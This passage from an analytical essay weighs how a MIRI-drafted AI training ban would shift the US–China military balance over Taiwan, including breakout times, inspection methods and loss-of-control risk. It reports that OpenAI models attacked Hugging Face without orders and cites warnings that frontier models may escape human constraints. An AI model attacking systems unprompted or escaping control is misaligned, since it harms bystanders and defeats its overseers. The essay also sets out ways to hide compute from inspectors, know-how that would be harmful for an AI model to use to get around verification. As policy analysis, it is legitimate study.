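| Directing drones after jamming has cut their links | Existing models for simple targets, future ones for hard cases | Unclear |
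| Breaking into well-defended networks | Future general models | China |

A ban would favor the defenders in a war over Taiwan, because better AI would help the attacker more with finding targets and coordinating forces. The PLA would have to search for carriers in a large ocean and launchers in mountains and cities, while its own invasion fleet of hundreds of ships couldn't hide in the Taiwan Strait. A landing under fire is also harder to coordinate than an attack on one. In cyber operations, a ban would favor China, which trails the United States.

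The PLA would rely almost entirely on AI that already exists if it fought in 2027, the year by which it is supposed to be ready. A ban that began early that year could hardly affect its drones or missiles, because nothing new would reach units before the year ended. The outcome would depend on the ships and missiles each side had in service.

Suppose the PLA's ships can carry 25,000 soldiers at a time and make five crossings. If missiles and mines sink 10% of the ships on each trip to the island, about 92,000 soldiers arrive. If they sink 30%, only about 49,000 do. The loss rate depends mostly on how many anti-ship weapons the defenders have and how many of their launchers survive. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, public war games suggest that American forces could run out of munitions within weeks in a war with China. Heath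 adds that Chinese forces frequently inflict heavy losses on the Americans in such simulations.

The PLA has continued its preparations despite the purges. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes the last few years as "simultaneous disruption and progress". The PLA's limited sealift and airlift, which Jones and colleagues also count among its weaknesses, would hurt it more in distant waters than off China's coast. Cyber operations are the one American capability that a ban could noticeably reduce by the end of 2027, because a cyber unit can start using a new model within weeks. While the United States is short of missiles, even that reduction would help China, though probably not by much.

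By 2035 the missile shortage should be over if Congress keeps paying for replacements, and the PLA is supposed to be an intelligentized force. Under a ban it could still achieve much of that goal, because it would have had eight years to connect its sensors, train its officers and install 2027 models in its headquarters. In a race it would also have had eight years of better models, perhaps including some that could replan a failing landing or recognize a fake carrier. A ban could well hurt China by then, even if Chinese models stayed half a year behind American ones, because an invader would have more use for better models than a defender.

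American cyber units would have had better models too. If they could disable the PLA's command networks on the first day, the landing might fail before planning software made any difference. But the PLA could disconnect important networks, repair others and fall back on radios and written orders. Whether a ban would help or hurt China in 2035 depends largely on how long American units could keep their access to the PLA's networks once the fighting began, which probably neither military knows.

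All this assumes that nobody builds superintelligence by 2035. Without a ban, it is much harder to assume this about the middle of the century, when the PLA is supposed to be world-class. Iida describes PLA writers who expect AI to routinely share command with human officers in war. If a race produced AI that could command well, the country that used it better would probably win a war over Taiwan. That could be either country, since 25 years is ample time for China to build its own advanced chips or for the United States to rebuild its shipyards.

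Under a ban that lasted until then, both sides would fight with small models, improved versions of old general models and whatever their factories could build. China would have a better chance in such a war than against a superintelligent American force, but a worse chance than if it had won the race. MIRI's halt could also end sooner, if researchers learned how to make superintelligence safe. Both countries would then resume the race with the chip factories, power plants and engineers they had by then, and today's American lead of six or seven months would matter very little.

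## How cheating, inspection and loss of control would change the cost

The comparison so far assumes that both countries obey the ban and that people stay in control of whatever AI they build. A country that secretly trained new models could undo much of the ban's effect on the military balance, and preventing this means letting foreigners inspect military computers. If advanced AI might escape its makers' control, a country that gives it up also avoids that danger.

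### What a secret model would be worth

In the invented example where the United States would have stayed ahead in a race, the ban leaves China 5 points behind instead of 20. If the United States then secretly trains models worth another 20 points, China is 25 points behind, 5 points worse off than without the ban. If only China cheats, it ends up 15 points ahead. A Chinese planner who worried only about American cheating should still prefer the ban if he thought the chance of it was below 75%.

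Cheating on a ban would be most useful for cyber operations, because the need for secrecy would limit how a country could use a new model. A cyber unit of a few dozen people could use one for years, since its victims would see the intrusion but not the model behind it. A model for planning a landing on Taiwan would have to reach staff officers in many headquarters, any of whom might reveal it.

Running the model would be easier to hide than training it, because the 16 H100s the draft allows outside monitored sites would be enough to run it. Scher and colleagues also concede that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell what an existing one is being used for. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a cheat before training ended.

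### How fast a country could break out

In arms control, breakout means a dash for a forbidden weapon before anyone else can stop it. MIRI's draft leaves the world's AI chips in existence, so the dash could be short. With $n$ chips that each perform $r$ useful operations a second, a training run of $C$ operations takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,r}$$

The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. Their figures stop at $10^{24}$ FLOP, the draft's limit. The column for $10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly today's frontier, extends their figures.

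| H100-equivalents | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Allowed without monitoring |

Passing the limit in three hours would give a country nothing new, since dozens of existing models are larger. Getting beyond today's best models would take longer than the times in the table, because developers also need trial runs. A cheat who wants to stay hidden has to use few chips and wait years. Using every chip available would let the cheat finish within weeks, but someone would probably notice.

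If both countries openly raced to train banned AI, the United States would need less time. Suppose it could use a million H100-equivalents for a training run and China 200,000, which matches the five-to-one ratio in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 12 days in the United States and 58 in China. A run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would take about four months in the United States and 19 in China. American laboratories would also start with better models, and their lead of six or seven months would matter more than the difference in chips for the smaller run but less for the larger one.

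The lead in models may not last. In September the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) wrote in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. The lead in chips could also fade during a long ban. AI chips typically last only a few years, so each country's ability to break out would come to depend on what its factories had made since the ban began. For this reason, the draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, though only if Washington and Beijing agree.

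A country could also leave the agreement legally, with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, so a government that wanted to race would have little reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. The PLA would be unlikely to accept an American off switch in data centers it relied on in wartime. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen breakout time to perhaps a decade or more, but both militaries would lose much of the AI they already use.

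### Who could hide a program better

China may be better placed to cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Most are presumably in commercial data centers that Beijing could find and declare. If it kept 5% of them hidden in one place, it would have 5,000 to 50,000 chips. Training with $10^{26}$ FLOP would take about eight months on 5,000 chips and 23 days on 50,000. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the smaller group would need 3.5 megawatts before cooling, which could pass for the power use of an ordinary factory. The larger group would need 35 megawatts and be harder to disguise.

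The United States also has secret programs, but for a secret AI project it would need help from companies whose staff talk to journalists. One of them, Anthropic, has already fought the Pentagon in court over how the military may use its models. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would risk much more than an American one. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but this helps only those who can leave the country.

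### How MIRI would catch a cheat

Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, which is possible because few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If Beijing kept inspectors out of its own chip factories, those factories would have to stop making AI chips. For chips already sold, investigators would compare what owners declare with sales records, electricity use and information from the black market.

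At declared sites, inspectors have to establish that the chips are running old models, not training new ones. Training requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas small groups of chips can answer questions separately, so slow cables between the groups make training impractical without affecting most ordinary use. Operators would also log what their chips do, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work to see whether the results match. If an operator falsified 5% of the log and inspectors reran 100 random entries, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one false entry ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). These methods work only for chips that inspectors know about.

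Scher and colleagues would like chips that report on their own use, but estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to watch the chips on site.

The United States and China would also interview each other's researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believe that only hundreds are critical to frontier models. If 50 of those people vanished from public life, someone would probably notice. Interviews may reveal less, because an official from the researcher's own country may sit in.

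Both countries would keep using their own intelligence services, which can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Each would promise not to interfere with the satellites the other uses to find them. That promise conflicts with the PLA's war plans, since the PLA practices jamming American satellites and might want to blind them over Taiwan. Some of the satellites that watch Chinese ports could also watch Chinese data centers, so a war would weaken verification just when both sides had the strongest reason to cheat.

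A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. However, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, though the other side would at least learn something from a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, has a better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Inspectors might also arrive too late, because a finished model with a trillion parameters fits on a pocket-sized drive.

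MIRI argues that a cheat would have to hide the research as well as the final training run, which helps inspectors a great deal. Suppose these methods together have a 15% chance of exposing a secret project each month. An eight-month project would have a 27% chance of staying hidden, but one that needed two years for research, construction and training would have only a 2% chance.

Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well their measures would work, and list secret state projects among the ways the agreement might fail. Governments could build hidden sites before signing. A few researchers with a new method and ordinary computers might leave inspectors almost nothing to find. Even a false suspicion could end the agreement, since leaders might decide that building superintelligence themselves was safer than waiting for a rival to do it.

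### What inspectors would learn about the PLA

China has the most to fear from the United States breaking out of the ban, so it should want strict verification. But strict verification would also expose China's own military, which depends on secrecy more than the US military does.

The PLA would have to register the location of every large group of AI chips, along with the chips' types, serial numbers and links to one another, and update the register every 90 days. It would also need approval to move any of them, normally with two weeks' notice. In a war, American planners would know from the register where to find some of the key nodes that the PLA's own theorists advise attackers to look for. Serial numbers could reveal how the PLA got American chips. Even power-meter readings could reveal unusual activity, such as a command's data center suddenly running at full capacity in the middle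 of the night.

Inspectors might also find less military AI than they expected. A rival who cannot see the PLA's AI has to assume it might work well. If American officials found a theater command's computers idle, they would stop worrying about them, and the PLA would lose some deterrence without losing any capability.

The PLA could legally keep much of this out of sight by running existing models on 16 chips or fewer at each headquarters. Inspections would mainly expose large sites for intelligence, cyber operations and scientific computing. Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of what the rules cover, which would include the American machines that simulate nuclear warheads. So the Pentagon would also have to show Chinese officials things it has never shown them.

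Besides the lighter checks at sensitive sites, the draft contains three safeguards:

- inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site
- the inspected country can reject individual members of a challenge inspection team
- the technical body may share summaries of its tests on a model without giving other countries the model

There are precedents for checking a site without seeing everything in it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside the gates of a former missile factory and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material. But chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they can fit in a pocket, and a seal on a chip cluster works only while the cluster is switched off. Meters outside a data center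 can measure power, heat and network traffic, though Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably also require some checks inside.

The safeguards also partly contradict one another. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A PLA security officer would have to assume that whatever an inspector wrote down would reach American intelligence.

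Inspection would probably hurt China more than the United States, because less is publicly known about the PLA's computing. That harm still seems smaller than the harm from an undetected American program, which could give the United States the cyber models that the ban was supposed to stop. The PLA may disagree, because it has hidden its weaknesses for decades.

### When forgoing AI is partly a gain

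So far, every model that China gives up has counted as a loss. Suppose better AI would add 30 points to China's military strength, as in the invented example, but losing control of it would cost 1,000, because there might be no China left to defend. If the chance of losing control is $p$, the expected value of the AI is

$$V = 30\,(1-p) - 1000\,p$$

This falls to zero when $p$ is about 2.9%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, which would make $V$ about −73. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would get a $V$ of about +29 and still see the ban as a loss. The formula for relative cost leaves out this risk, since a disaster that destroyed both countries would leave neither ahead.

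China cannot avoid the danger of a loss of control over AI by itself. If a race carried a 6% chance that an American laboratory would lose control of its AI and a 4% chance that a Chinese one would, the combined risk would be almost 10%. If only China stopped, the risk would still be 6%. Because the United States has more chips and better models, much of the risk to China comes from American AI, which Beijing can limit only through an agreement.

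Less extreme failures matter to a military too. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without orders. If a PLA model did the same to an American power grid during a crisis, it could start a war that Beijing had not chosen. The PLA already spends much effort on the loyalty of its officers, so it has its own reasons to worry about software that may not obey. A ban would stop the risk of such an attack from growing with each new generation of models, but it would not remove the risk, because the PLA would keep models that can already do this kind of damage.

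### What the party and the PLA say about it

The PLA's researchers have published little on loss of control. Wang and colleagues suggest it as a topic for talks between American and Chinese experts, along with escalation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have warned of an arms race in military AI. Their warning concerns what governments will do with the technology, so it would support an agreement even if AI systems always stayed under human control.

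The strongest Chinese warning came from the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. On November 16, 2026, it published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the byline Qing Yuan. According to the article, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on November 27.

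On military AI, the *Qiushi* article warns that intelligent command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict. PLA theorists usually count that speed as an advantage. The article also points out that the existing laws of war don't fit autonomous weapons and leave it unclear who is responsible for a war crime.

Qing Yuan's article calls for AI that always remains under human control and for red lines that nobody may cross, but it does not propose a halt. It supports giving industry room to experiment and opposes forcing one regulatory model on every country. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief. It blames export controls and exclusive clubs of countries for the lack of trust that makes talks on military AI so difficult. A worldwide limit on training, with American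 inspectors in Chinese data centers, would go far beyond these proposals.

Readers disagree about how much official weight the warning carries. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

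Official media had raised the theme before. In January *People's Daily* (2026), the party's main newspaper, had printed a conversation with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary added that such a horse may run wild without reins.

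Chinese companies are working toward the kind of AI that the *Qiushi* article warns about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AI to match people but don't yet take superintelligence seriously. If the leadership thinks the same way, it will mostly see a ban as a loss. The *Qiushi* article makes it somewhat more likely that this view could change.

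### China's promises and the PLA's purchases

China officially holds that people must stay in control of AI weapons. In a December 2021 position paper, the government also asked all countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That request is hard to reconcile with the "generational gap" that a professor at the PLA's technology university has called for.

A 2022 Chinese working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons defines unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count, as the text seems to imply, the definition covers almost nothing that a military would want to buy, and a swarm that its operator can recall would be acceptable.

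On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

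Such a promise is loose enough to fit most of what the PLA has publicly asked for. A commander who picks from a list of options is involved, even if he approves the first one every time. The order-dispatch scheme, in which software assigns strikes by itself, is harder to reconcile with the promise, unless drawing up the target list counts as involvement. The same is true of drones that choose new targets after losing contact with their operator. But the scheme is only a proposal, and the public requests for swarms don't show what the drones would do without a link, so neither proves that China is breaking its word.

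Xi made a more specific promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Scher and colleagues treat that agreement as a foundation for the early steps toward their ban. The PLA's public purchase requests don't cover nuclear command, so nobody can compare the promise with what the PLA is buying. The agreement also leaves open how much AI may do before the decision. The Pentagon has reported that China is working toward the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. A Chinese leader would then have only minutes to decide, and might have to rely on software to determine whether the attack was real.
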